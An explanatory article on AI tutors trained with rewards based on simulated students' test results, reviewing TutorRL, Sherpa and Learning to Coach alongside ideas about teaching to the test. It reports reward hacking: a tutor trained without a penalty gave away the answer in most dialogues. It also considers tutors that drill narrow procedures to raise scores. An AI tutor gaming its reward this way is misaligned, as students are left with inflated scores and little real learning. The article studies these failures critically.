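# Teaching to the test in AI tutors rewarded on post-dialogue assessments

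## Rewarding a tutor on a test, and what teaching to the test means

An AI tutor is a language model, a program that generates text, used to teach someone through conversation. The student brings a problem, the tutor asks questions and gives hints, and the student tries to reach the answer. Developers usually build these tutors from general-purpose models, which are poor teachers at first because their training rewarded them for answering questions. When a student gives them a homework problem, these models tend to return the solution.

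Developers can write teaching rules into a tutoring model's instructions or have it imitate transcripts of human tutors. More recently, some have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The tutor's reward can be the student's result on a test problem attempted after the conversation. Schools have long judged teachers by their students' test results, and critics complain that this pressure leads teachers to prepare students for the test at the expense of the subject. The same complaint could apply to an AI tutor.

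### The training loop

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the procedure in full. For example, the problem might be to find the original price of a jacket that costs $60 after a 25% discount. The answer is $80.

The tutor discusses the problem with a simulated student, which is a second language model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and kept its weights fixed during training. In about half the dialogues, the student starts with its own attempt, which may be wrong; in the rest, the tutor starts. The conversation runs until the tutor ends it or it reaches 16 turns. The student model then takes the post-dialogue test, answering the problem several times because its answers vary. The share of correct answers is its solve rate. If 12 of 16 attempts give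 the correct answer, $80, the solve rate is 0.75. The tutor's reward is the solve rate adjusted for teaching quality, as judged by other language models.

A single reward is hard to interpret, since 0.75 might be good for a hard problem and bad for an easy one. The researchers therefore run eight complete dialogues on the same problem and compare each reward with the group's average. The update makes the tutor's words more likely to recur if the dialogue scored above average and less likely if it scored below. It does not train on the student's words. Every tutor turn in a dialogue gets the same credit, and nobody marks which hints helped.

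The training set held 10,000 problems, so the tutor learns general habits rather than facts about any one problem. If dialogues in which the tutor states a recipe and rehearses it tend to score above their group's average, the tutor will learn to state and rehearse recipes for any problem it is given.

The reward and the subject taught vary between designs. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) reward the learning gain, which is the student's score after teaching minus the score before. They divide it by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as 0.5, half the distance to a perfect score. *StudentSim* (2026) uses chess rather than mathematics. The student revises a move after reading the tutor's guidance, and the quality of the new move determines the reward.

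The choice of simulated student matters a good deal. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes a common design, in which a language model predicts the student's next utterance from the conversation so far and a prompt on how to behave, sometimes with a persona. Developers may also train the model on real students' writing. Macina and colleagues use no persona, arguing that their small model's errors are then real rather than acted. In the chess project, when GPT-5.4 was prompted to play the student and supplied the reward, competitive players rated the resulting tutor as less accurate than one with no reinforcement learning. A simulator that the researchers had trained for the role produced a better tutor on every scale the players used.

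### One jacket and several tests

A tutor can get a student to $80 in different ways. It can give the answer. It can drill a rule, "divide by one minus the rate", so that the student computes 60 ÷ 0.75. Or it can help the student see that the new price is the old price times a multiplier, here 0.75, so finding the old price means undoing the multiplication. The table follows three students, one taught in each way, through three problems.

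| | $60 after 25% off | $72 after 20% off | $60 after a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct original price | $80 | $90 | $50 |
| Student who heard the answer | $80 | no method | no method |
| Student drilled on the rule | $80 | $90 | $75 |
| Student who grasps the multiplier | $80 | $90 | $50 |

A same-problem test gives students the left-hand problem again after the dialogue. All three students pass it, so their tutors would all receive the same reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a reward compresses many qualities into one score, so different behaviours can receive the same score and training does not favour the better one. If the worse one is easier to produce, training will tend towards it.

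The $72 jacket problem is a held-out item if neither the tutor nor the student saw it during the dialogue. Solving it is near transfer, since the numbers or the story change but the structure of the solution stays the same. Macina and colleagues build their test problems this way. Such a problem can be used to identify students who only heard the answer, but not to distinguish drill from understanding, because dividing by one minus the rate works for every discount.

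Only the problem about a 20% price rise distinguishes the drilled student from one who understands the method. The drilled student divides 60 by 0.8 and answers $75, but the price rose to $60, so the original price must have been lower. This student learned an item-specific procedure, which solves the tested kind of problem but fails when the structure changes. Solving the price-rise problem counts as far transfer here because the student has to adapt the method and divide by 1.2.

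Psychologists often use the term for more distant transfer, such as applying a strategy from chess to politics. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that a century of dispute over whether far transfer happens made little progress because researchers failed to specify in what respect the transfer was far. They list nine dimensions, including the knowledge domain, the physical setting and the time elapsed, and they reject the idea of a single effect size. On their scheme, the price-rise problem is far only in the procedure it demands. It is still about shop prices, and the student may meet it a minute later in the same window, so it is an easy test of far transfer for a tutor's students to pass.

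A delayed retention check tests whether learning lasts by giving the problem days or weeks after teaching, without help. By then, both the drilled student and the student who understood may have forgotten whether to divide or multiply, but the one who understood has some chance of working the method out again. Retention does not guarantee transfer, since someone may remember the discount rule perfectly for a year and still answer $75. The training loop has no natural place for a delay, because a frozen student has no memory beyond the text it is given. Macina and colleagues state that their student's knowledge is whatever the dialogue history enables it to do.

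### Teaching the items and teaching the curriculum

James Popham, a testing specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew a distinction for schoolteachers that applies closely to the jacket example. In *Teaching to the Test?* (2001), published by ASCD, an association of educators, Popham separates item-teaching from curriculum-teaching. Item-teaching organises lessons around the actual questions on a test or close copies of them. If the test has Gloria eating 3 of 14 pears, a practice question in which Joe eats 3 of 14 bananas is a close copy, because it requires the same thinking. Curriculum-teaching aims at the body of knowledge or skill that the questions are drawn from. In a separate article, *Teaching to the Test*, Popham advises educators to drop the phrase as too vague and state whether they mean teaching to the items or to the curricular aim.

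The objection to item-teaching is that it makes a test score a poor guide to how much of the domain a student knows. Popham gives the example of a vocabulary test that samples 25 words from a list of 500. Under ordinary teaching, a student who gets 15 of the 25 right, or 60%, knows roughly 60% of the list, and a teacher can plan on that basis. If the teacher drills the 25 test words, the student's score rises from 60% to 100%, but the number of words the student knows rises only from about 300 to about 310, or from 60% to 62% of the list. Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in mastery of the domain the test samples. An audit test is a second test of the same domain that carries no reward, so teachers have no incentive to drill for it. In this example, an audit test of 25 other words from the list would still put the student near 60%.

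Teaching to the test can inflate scores even if every question on the test is a good one. In Education Week (2008), Daniel Koretz, who studies testing at Harvard, compares an achievement test to an opinion poll because the test must leave out most of the domain it measures. This does little harm while nobody has a stake in the result. Once the stakes are high, teachers have a strong incentive to concentrate on what the test includes and neglect what it omits.

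Whether the student drilled on the jacket problem shows score inflation depends on what the test was meant to sample. The student has mastered "original prices after a discount" but perhaps only half of "percentage change". Popham argued that a high-stakes test should come with a description of its content clear enough to plan lessons from, because without one a teacher under pressure may have little alternative to teaching the items. A tutor in the training loop is in roughly that position, since it gets a score but no indication of which domain the problem represents. By Popham's standard, the $72 jacket problem is also close to a copy of the tested item. A reward based on near transfer can therefore remove the tutor's gain from handing over answers while still rewarding item-teaching.

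A rising score doesn't show which kind of teaching produced it. Popham describes a hypothetical fifth-grade teacher who works from a copied test and whose class climbs from the 45th percentile to the 83rd, but he concedes that excellent teaching could also raise scores sharply. Similarly, a rising reward curve in a training run doesn't show which kind of teaching the AI tutor is using.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

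Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, set out Campbell's law in his 1976 article *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. The law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it should track. As a result, the indicator stops being informative and the work it measures gets worse. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, calls the article a flashpoint in the debate over school accountability.

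Campbell's evidence was, by his own account, mostly anecdotal, and ranged from police clearance rates to Soviet production quotas. He thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators of what pupils have achieved under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that scores lose this value and distort the teaching when they become its goal. His clearest case came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test score, which is very nearly the reward in the training loop. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and an outside evaluator caught them. They argued in their defense that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test. Campbell added that people were still arguing over whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar items from other tests, which is the question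 the $72 jacket raises.

According to the Fordham Institute, he considered measurement essential and wanted safeguards against its distortion. His text supports this reading.

Writers on AI cite Goodhart's law more often than Campbell's law. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose essay *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) first appeared in 1975. Goodhart's law describes how a statistical regularity breaks down when someone uses it for control, whereas Campbell's law describes how people corrupt a measure, and the activity behind it, because decisions depend on it. Neither man wrote the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* credits it to Strathern in 1997.

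Goodhart's version fits a tutor in training more easily, since the tutor need not intend any corruption. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the effect into four mechanisms and illustrate one with schooling. Two tests correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests in general. If a teacher then trains everyone in test-taking, the remaining differences between students come from other causes, and the correlation between the two tests is likely to fall. Similarly, even if a developer has found that same-problem success correlates with understanding in ordinary tutoring, they cannot assume that the correlation will hold after thousands of training updates aimed at increasing that success.

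### Why training might favour the drill

A model from economics gives a way, at least in theory, to tell a harmful reward from a harmless one, which neither law does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It opens with the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam.

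In the model, a teacher divides attention between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Attention takes effort, and the teacher gives each task more of it until the pay for a little extra attention only just makes up for the extra effort. Suppose the effort depends only on the total amount of attention. The teacher then gives all of it to whichever task pays more. Higher-order thinking earns no extra pay because nobody can measure it, so the teacher will attend to both only if basic skills earn no extra pay either. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even when an accurate test is available. Their conclusion relies on the reasonable assumption that people do some work willingly without a bonus.

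The general result depends on how the tasks interact. The best bonus for basic skills is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, C₁₂ is how much effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking rises. If the tasks compete for the teacher's attention, C₁₂ is positive, the bonus should shrink, and it can reach zero. If teaching one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow. Paying for test scores is then a good idea, and more so the stronger the link.

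An invented example transfers this to a tutor. The tutor has 10 turns and spends x of them drilling the procedure and the remaining 10 − x building understanding. The student's chance of success afterwards is

same problem: 0.2 + 0.07x + 0.03(10 − x) = 0.5 + 0.04x

changed problem: 0.2 + 0.01x + 0.05(10 − x) = 0.7 − 0.04x

Replacing a turn of explanation with a turn of drill raises the student's success rate by four percentage points on the tutored problem and lowers it by four on the changed one. A reward for success on the tutored problem is highest with ten turns of drill (x = 10), when the student succeeds 90% of the time on that problem and 30% on the changed one. A reward for success on the changed problem is highest with no drill (x = 0), when the student succeeds 50% of the time on the tutored problem and 70% on the changed one.

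Training would move the tutor to either extreme of drilling, depending on which problem is used for scoring, without the tutor planning it. Suppose three dialogues on one problem contain three, five and seven turns of drill, and their expected scores on that same problem are 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78. The dialogue with seven scores above the average, so the tutor drills slightly more next time, and the comparison repeats from there. If the same dialogues are scored on the changed problem, they score 0.58, 0.50 and 0.42, and the tutor drills slightly less next time.

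When the reward combines both tests in this example, the best allocation is still all drill or no drill, unless the two tests are weighted equally. With weight w on the same problem and 1 − w on the changed one, the total reward for x turns of drill is 0.7 − 0.2w + 0.04(2w − 1)x, which rises with x when w is above one half and falls when w is below it. At w = 0.6, all drill earns 0.66 and no drill earns 0.58; at w = 0.4, they earn 0.54 and 0.62. At exactly one half, every allocation earns 0.6, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. The switch is abrupt because the example assumes that every turn of the same kind helps equally. If each further turn helped less than the one before, the best allocation could move gradually with the weights.

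An evaluation could miss teaching to the test in this example, because drill also raises success on the changed problem, from 0.2 before teaching to 0.3 after. A developer who checked only for a positive learning gain on new problems would find one and might be satisfied, though explanation would have brought the student to 0.7. The proper check is to compare the result with what another tutor could have achieved in the same ten turns. A commentary on Holmstrom's work in Education Next makes a related point about schools. If every school spends three weeks on test preparation, scores still rank pupils about correctly, but the pupils have lost three weeks to activities that build few lasting skills.

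Holmstrom and Milgrom's favoured remedy, a fixed wage, does not work for AI tutors. A human teacher on a fixed wage still has ordinary reasons to teach well, but a model trained on a constant reward gets no useful update and keeps giving answers as it did before. Designers therefore have to change what they measure.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 model to AI training. Reward hacking is the field's term for scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. In their model, output quality has many dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the AI system has limited effort. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the evaluation drives behaviour; the remainder, 1 − λ, reflects aims the system has already absorbed. If a dimension is worth w to the designer, its effective weight is λr + (1 − λ)w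 when the evaluation rewards it at rate r, and (1 − λ)w when the evaluation leaves it out. They prove that the system never puts more effort into uncovered dimensions than the designer would choose, and puts in strictly less under standard conditions.

Suppose drill and understanding are equally valuable (w = 1 for each), the test covers only drill (r = 1 for drill and 0 for understanding), λ is one half, and returns grow as the square root of the turns spent. The effective weights are then 1 for drill and 0.5 for understanding, so the tutor does best by spending eight of ten turns on drill and two on explanation, while the designer would have wanted five of each. If returns start out less steep, a dimension the test doesn't cover can receive no effort in the paper's analysis, which again gives a tutor that only drills.

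The practical addition is a distortion index, which divides a quality's effective weight by its true weight. Here it is 1 for drill and 0.5 for understanding. Nobody can inspect a human teacher's incentives this way, but an AI developer has the reward model and can, in principle, compute which qualities training will neglect before releasing anything. This is harder for tutors because a solve rate comes from sampling another model's answers. A developer would have to estimate r by experiment, and would still have to decide how much understanding is worth.

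The theorem is also weaker than the word "equilibrium" in its title may suggest, because it establishes the direction of the distortion but not its size. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on covered qualities can also improve uncovered ones when the two go together, which reduces the distortion, and they leave experimental tests to future work. *The Assistance Dilemma* offers a hint of both the spillover and the distortion in a real tutor. After training, that tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although justification was not part of the reward. It also stopped withdrawing its help as the student progressed, which Macina and colleagues attribute to the fact that fading support helps only beyond a single-problem dialogue.

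The trade-off in the ten-turn example depends on the numbers chosen, and real tutors may not face it. If each turn of explanation added 0.075 to same-problem success instead of 0.03, it would add slightly more than a turn of drill. Explanation alone would then bring the student to 95% on the same problem and drill alone to 90%, so even the narrow reward would select the tutor that explains. To find out whether real tutors face the trade-off, researchers have to give students of the same tutor both the rewarded test and a changed one, and compare the results with those of a tutor trained on a different reward.

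## Tutors rewarded on the problem they just taught

Researchers have come close to making that comparison for one AI tutor, now known as TutorRL. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained it at ETH Zurich, basing its reward mainly on a test of the problem it had just taught. In October 2026, a team with some of the same members tested TutorRL's students on both the problem it had taught them and a new one, and compared their results with those of students taught by the untrained model. The same month, researchers at Stanford and two other American universities released Sherpa, whose tutor is also rewarded for how students do on the problem it has just taught. Sherpa is the best evidence so far that such a narrow reward can teach a tutor general skill.

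### TutorRL's reward and results

TutorRL's reward for a dialogue is, apart from small adjustments for format and length,

r = s + (p − 1)λ.

Here s is the student's solve rate over eight attempts at the tutored problem after the dialogue. The value of p is 1 if all the language models judging the teaching accept the dialogue, and 0 if any of them rejects it. The reward is s for an accepted dialogue and s − λ for a rejected one, where λ is a penalty that the developers set in advance.

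Suppose one tutor recites the solution, so its student is right every time, but the judges object. Another tutor brings its student to a solve rate of 0.5 using methods the judges accept. With λ at 0.75, the first tutor earns a reward of 0.25 and the second earns 0.5. With λ at 0, the first earns 1 and the second still earns 0.5.

The judges work from two prompts. Under the first, they reject a tutor that gives away the answer or solves key steps without involving the student. Under the second, which concerns style, they reject long messages and tutors that do most of the talking. Neither prompt covers whether the student could now solve a different problem.

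The solve rate doesn't show this either, because copying, drill and understanding all raise it, as they do on any test that reuses the taught problem. Copying is easy here because the student can still see the whole conversation.

The problems came from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept those with a single numerical answer that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time, and set aside 500 for evaluation. The student averaged 25% on these problems. The tutor, which began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged only 66%, so it often taught problems it could not reliably solve. A training run took about two days on four graphics processors and cost around $400.

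| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the 36-point rise mostly measures how well the student copies. The results with a penalty are more encouraging, because students still gained two to three times as much as with the untrained model while the tutor gave away fewer answers. The figures don't fall smoothly as λ rises, which suggests that training runs differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

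The 500 evaluation problems were new to the tutor, but each student took its test on the problem the tutor had just taught, so the problems are not held-out items in the sense used here. The table shows that the tutor's habits carry over to new problems, but it does not show whether the student's learning does.

Some of what the tutor learned showed in its style. The MathTutorBench benchmark scores single tutoring replies, partly by having a separately trained model compare each reply with one from a human teacher. On its scaffolding task (guiding a student through a problem), the untrained model beat the human teacher 37% of the time. Training on the solve rate alone, with λ at 0, barely changed this (39%), while training with λ at 1.25 raised it to 57%. The improvement in style therefore seems to have depended on the judges.

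Judgements of a tutor's style can still be a poor guide to how well it teaches. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one dialogue as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone means to square a number but presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the right key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ at 0.75, leads the student to 81, states that this would have been the correct answer, and congratulates the student on working it out alone. The solve rate covers only the problem just taught, but it would have penalised this dialogue because 81 is wrong.

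Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a test on the problem just taught is narrow. They write that a delayed test of transfer would be the real measure of learning, and they leave that test to future work.

### The retest on unseen variants

Macina and colleagues ran the public version of the tutor, TutorRL-7B, and its untrained base model through 494 problems, each paired with a near-transfer variant. In one pair, the tutored problem is to find m² − 2m + 1, given that m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. Since m² − 2m = 7, the answer is 8. The variant is to find r² − 5r + 10, given that r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, and the same method gives 14.

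On both tests the researchers hid the tutor's words, so the student could use only what it had written. The gains below are shares of the possible improvement, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage points in the earlier table. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Tutor | Gain on the same problem | Gain on the unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | +0.18 (0.14 to 0.22) | +0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) |
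| TutorRL-7B | +0.22 (0.17 to 0.26) | +0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |

TutorRL has a 0.04 advantage over its base model on the kind of test that set its reward, but no advantage on the variant. A tutor that had become better at teaching in general should have raised gains on both, so this result fits the worry about teaching to the test.

However, the differences are too small to prove much. If the two tutors' results are treated as independent, the advantage of 0.04 on the same problem has a margin of error of about 0.06, and the deficit of 0.01 on the variant has a margin of about 0.05. The concern about teaching to the test rests on the gap between these two figures, which is 0.05 with a margin of roughly 0.08. Both tutors taught the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison could narrow these margins. The results are compatible with training having helped equally on both tests, and also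 with a trade-off about twice as large as the one in the table.

TutorRL's students did better on the taught problem than on the variant, as would be expected after any competent lesson, because a student that has just worked through a problem still has its working in view, often including the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that took no part in this training, produced a much wider gap, with gains of 0.41 on the taught problem and 0.21 on the variant. The reward's effect can therefore be judged only by the change from the base model.

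The retest also differed from TutorRL's training in that the student could no longer reread the tutor's explanations. The judge was different as well, and classified the untrained model as giving away the solution in 93% of dialogues, compared with 29% in the original evaluation. It is unclear which of the tutors in the earlier table the public version resembles, because neither the retest nor the model card for eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the value of λ.

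A student drilled in a procedure can pass a near-transfer test, so even a large and certain deficit on the variants would not show that TutorRL drills procedures. In the example about roots, the steps "replace the first two terms with the constant, then add" solve both problems. Failure on the variant would suggest something narrower than drill, such as learning tied to the particular numbers. To test for drill, the researchers could keep the first equation and ask for m − 7/m. To get the answer, 2, the student has to see that they can divide the equation by m.

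All these figures also come from one frozen student model. Macina and colleagues call the simulated gain "a weak instrument for ranking tutors", because every competent tutor they tried produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29 on the variants.

Simulated students may not respond as real ones would. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compared simulated replies with what middle-school students had written to human tutors. One simulator, GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from TutorRL's student, made the same kind of conversational move as the real student, such as answering a question, about half the time. Where the real student had made a mistake, it made the same mistake in about 2% of cases. This standard is hard to meet, since even models trained on students' own messages reached no more than 8%. Still, a difference of a few hundredths between two tutors could easily disappear or reverse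 with a student that makes different mistakes.

### Sherpa's students and its filter on answers

*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same-problem test but changed the student. The tutor is Qwen3-8B, and the student is Qwen3-1.7B, a much weaker model that solves 36% of the evaluation problems unaided. The problems come from MATH, a standard set of competition-style questions. The researchers removed those that the tutor could not handle or the student could already solve, which left 759 for training and 528 for evaluation.

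The tutor solves the problem in private and keeps its draft. It then teaches for up to ten turns, and the student attempts the same problem eight times with the dialogue in view. The reward is the student's learning gain. Since the tutor cannot change a frozen student's score before the lesson, this reward favours the same behaviour as the solve rate on those eight attempts would alone. In this respect, the reward resembles TutorRL's with λ at 0, which produced a tutor that gave away nearly every answer.

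Sherpa prevents this with a filter between tutor and student, which Xu and colleagues call the guidance gate. Another language model reads each message from the tutor and blocks it if it contains the final answer or a numerical expression equal to it. For the jacket that costs $60 after a 25% discount, the gate would block a message containing "60 ÷ 0.75" because it equals the answer, 80. The gate allows intermediate results and worked steps, so a message telling the student to subtract the rate from one and divide the new price by the result would pass. The student can't copy the final answer from the tutor, but the tutor can still drill the student on the procedure.

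A further filter creates the student archetypes, which are simulated students that accept different kinds of help. Six of them each want one thing:

- an assessment of a specific part of their last attempt
- the reason why a step holds
- the current subgoal and how it helps
- one worked step and no more
- an independent check of a result
- a comparison of two plausible approaches

A seventh archetype has no preference. The main Sherpa tutor trained on this archetype and the three that wanted subgoals, comparisons or feedback on an attempt. The researchers kept the other three for evaluation.

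When a message fails either filter, the student model never sees it. The tutor receives a scripted complaint instead, and the turn earns no share of the reward. The tutor isn't told which archetype the student is and must work it out from the replies, but the complaints make this fairly easy. For example, a student who wants reasons may ask the tutor to explain why the step is valid before going on. Success with the three unfamiliar archetypes therefore depends partly on following an explicit request.

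The archetypes also share one underlying model, which doesn't learn any better from the help it supposedly prefers. Xu and colleagues tried student models from three families without the filter and found that much the same teaching strategies worked for all three, so they added the filter. The tutor learns to find out what help a student will accept and provide it, which is useful but different from diagnosing what the student has misunderstood.

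### What Sherpa's tutor learned

The table compares the untrained model with three trained versions. One was trained with Xu and colleagues' reimplementation of the TutorRL method, one with Sherpa using only the no-preference student, and one with Sherpa using all four training archetypes. The student columns give the percentage of test attempts that were correct after teaching. The last column gives the average share of MathTutorBench comparisons in which the tutor's reply beat the human teacher's.

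| Tutor | All seven archetypes | Three unfamiliar archetypes | All seven, with Llama-3.1-8B as student | MathTutorBench pedagogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6 | 47.9 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| TutorRL method | 52.7 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 63.2 |
| Sherpa, one archetype | 52.0 | 48.3 | 33.1 | 73.4 |
| Sherpa, four archetypes | 69.0 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 79.2 |

The full Sherpa tutor raised student accuracy from 48.6% to 69.0%, and two further training runs gave similar results. The improvement extended to problems, requests and student models that the tutor had not seen in training. With Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, as the student, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 21.7%. This breadth would be hard to explain if a same-problem reward could only teach tricks that suit the training problems or exploit one student's quirks.

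The reward alone does not explain it. With only the no-preference student in training, overall accuracy rose by about three points, and it fell below the untrained tutor's level when Llama was the student. The variety of students seems to matter at least as much as the choice of test. This is also relevant to the TutorRL retest, where a same-problem reward produced a tutor that looked slightly better with one simulated student and worse with another.

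Training with the single archetype accounts for 21 points of the 27-point rise in the pedagogy score on MathTutorBench, although students of that tutor hardly did better on the test. That score measures how a reply compares with a human teacher's, which can improve a good deal without much effect on what students can do. The full Sherpa tutor also became worse at locating the first mistake in a solution, a skill that matters for understanding a student. Its score on that task fell from 37.1% to 30.3%.

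Xu and colleagues then added penalties for messages that failed either filter. The MathTutorBench pedagogy score fell from 79.2% to 70.6% with a penalty of 0.25, and to 66.0% with a penalty of 0.5. They conclude that penalties based on predefined criteria harm generalisation, and that rewarding student improvement lets broader skill emerge. The student results support this only in part, because the smaller penalty left accuracy unchanged at 69.1%, while the larger one cut it to 57.5%.

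TutorRL's penalty had the opposite effect on the benchmark, where the penalised tutors scored better. The two findings may be compatible. Only the penalty discouraged TutorRL's tutors from reciting the solution, whereas Sherpa's filters already made a blocked message worthless, so a further penalty may mainly have made its tutor cautious. On this reading, a same-problem reward needs some protection against giving away answers, and building that protection into the student's environment works better than subtracting points.

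Xu and colleagues had 96 high-school teachers compare the trained tutor's next reply in a conversation with the untrained model's. They took 80 tutoring conversations from a Khan Academy dataset and made four versions of each, using a language model to append a request to the student's last message, such as asking for different approaches to compare. The teachers preferred the trained tutor in 728 of 960 judgments and the untrained model in 187, with 45 ties, so the trained tutor won 79.6% of the comparisons that had a winner. It won about as often on the two kinds of request it had not trained on. This is better evidence of good teaching than a benchmark score, because the judges were practising teachers. But they judged only single replies to explicit requests, and the comparison did not measure student learning.

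### What Sherpa's students learned

Sherpa's results show that the tutor's skill generalises, but they don't show that the student's knowledge does. A tutor that had learned to give students a recipe for any problem would also do well on 528 new ones, as long as the students could follow the recipe.

Some details are consistent with this. After training, an average dialogue contained 1.4 tutor messages that passed the filters, down from 2.6. A single accepted message raised the student's accuracy by about 25 points, compared with 4 before training. Short, effective lessons could come from clear explanation, or from messages that give nearly the whole solution and stop just before the answer.

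In one example shown to the human teachers, a student has a tangent function with asymptotes at 0, 2π and 4π and needs to find two constants, b and c. The untrained model works out both. The trained tutor describes two approaches, gives the formula for the period, sets up the equation π/|b| = 2π and invites the student to begin with that approach. This is better teaching than giving the solution, and a teacher might well write it. But the student then needs only a line of algebra to find b, so a correct answer afterwards would not show whether the student knew why the equation holds.

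Students who wanted exactly one worked step gained the least, from 47.8% to 51.8%. The tutor also met their request less often after training, with the share of its messages that did so falling from 26% to 21%. This may be because training taught it to put several steps into one message, since a tutor scored on the same problem is rewarded whenever the extra steps help the student finish.

None of Sherpa's evaluations can show whether the tutor teaches to the test. The appendices add other student models, a tutor from another model family, repeated training runs and variations in the training method, but the student is always tested on the problem just taught, straight after the lesson, with the accepted messages in view. No student is tested on a near-transfer variant or a problem that requires a changed method, and none is tested for retention after a delay.

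The omission is typical of the field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 88 pre-Sherpa studies of tutoring with language models. Ten measured learning in real students, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention.

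## A coach trained on the same problem or on new ones

TutorRL and Sherpa both rewarded their tutors on the problem just taught, so neither shows what its tutor would have learned from a different test. In September 2026, Microsoft researchers released Learning to Coach, a method they tried with two rewards. The coach model's reward depends either on another model's retry of the problem it has just attempted or on that model's attempts at new problems.

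The coach reads another model's attempt at a mathematics problem or a game and writes notes on it, rather than holding a conversation. The other model, called the actor, then tries again with the notes in its prompt. The actor's weights stay frozen, like those of a simulated student, so all the help it gets from the coach is in the notes. Reading them shows what the coach learned to write under each reward.

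### The two rewards

Suppose the coach has written notes e after an attempt at a problem or game x. Let c(z, e) be 1 if the actor succeeds at z with these notes in view, and 0 if it fails. The same-instance reward is

R(e) = c(x, e),

and the cross-instance reward is

R(e) = [c(z₁, e) + … + c(zₙ, e)] / n,

where z₁ to zₙ are other problems or games, which the researchers call probes. They used eight probes in mathematics and seven in the games. If the notes on one game lead the actor to win three of seven new ones, the cross-instance reward is 3/7, or about 0.43. The same-instance reward would ignore those seven games and depend only on a replay of the first.

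The coach writes eight alternative sets of notes on each attempt, and training compares their rewards as TutorRL's did for eight dialogues.

The mathematics problems came from a collection of about 14,000 with numerical answers. In the game FrozenLake, the player must cross a 3×3 board without falling into either of its two holes. In Sokoban, the player must push a box onto a target on a 6×6 board. An attempt at either game lasts at most five turns.

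The researchers left some of the rules out of the actor's instructions so that it had to discover them by playing. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, lists what they removed from the FrozenLake instructions: that H marks a hole, that falling into one loses the game, and that the goal is in the bottom-right corner. Notes on one board can therefore contain information that helps on every other board.

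### Results on retries and on new problems

The same-instance reward worked well for retries. Without notes, a small actor (Qwen3-1.7B) won 7.4% of FrozenLake games. After nine further attempts on the same board, with notes revised each time, it won 28.4% with an untrained coach and 73.0% with a trained one. In Sokoban, a larger actor's success rate was 9.1% without notes, 12.6% with the untrained coach and 29.5% with the trained one. Training the coach helped less in mathematics, where the largest actor (Qwen3-8B) solved 75.8% of problems without notes, 82.9% with the untrained coach and 85.6% with the trained one.

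Some of this skill carried over to other tasks. Coaches trained only on mathematics, with the same-instance reward, raised the actor's success on a FrozenLake retry from 23.4% to 26.3% and on a Sokoban retry from 7.6% to 9.4%. Sherpa's tutor, also trained on a narrow reward, likewise became somewhat better at helping with kinds of problems it had not trained on. But the coaches' gains were on retries of the same problem, so they do not show whether notes on one problem help with another.

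To measure that, the researchers took notes on 64 problems or games and gave each set to the actor as it attempted 250 others. Training with the cross-instance reward raised the actor's success on new FrozenLake boards far above its level without notes, but made little difference in mathematics, as the table shows.

| Notes in view | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 71.0% | 77.2% |
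| From the untrained coach | 49.9% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| From the trained coach | 51.3% | 63.7% | 78.4% |

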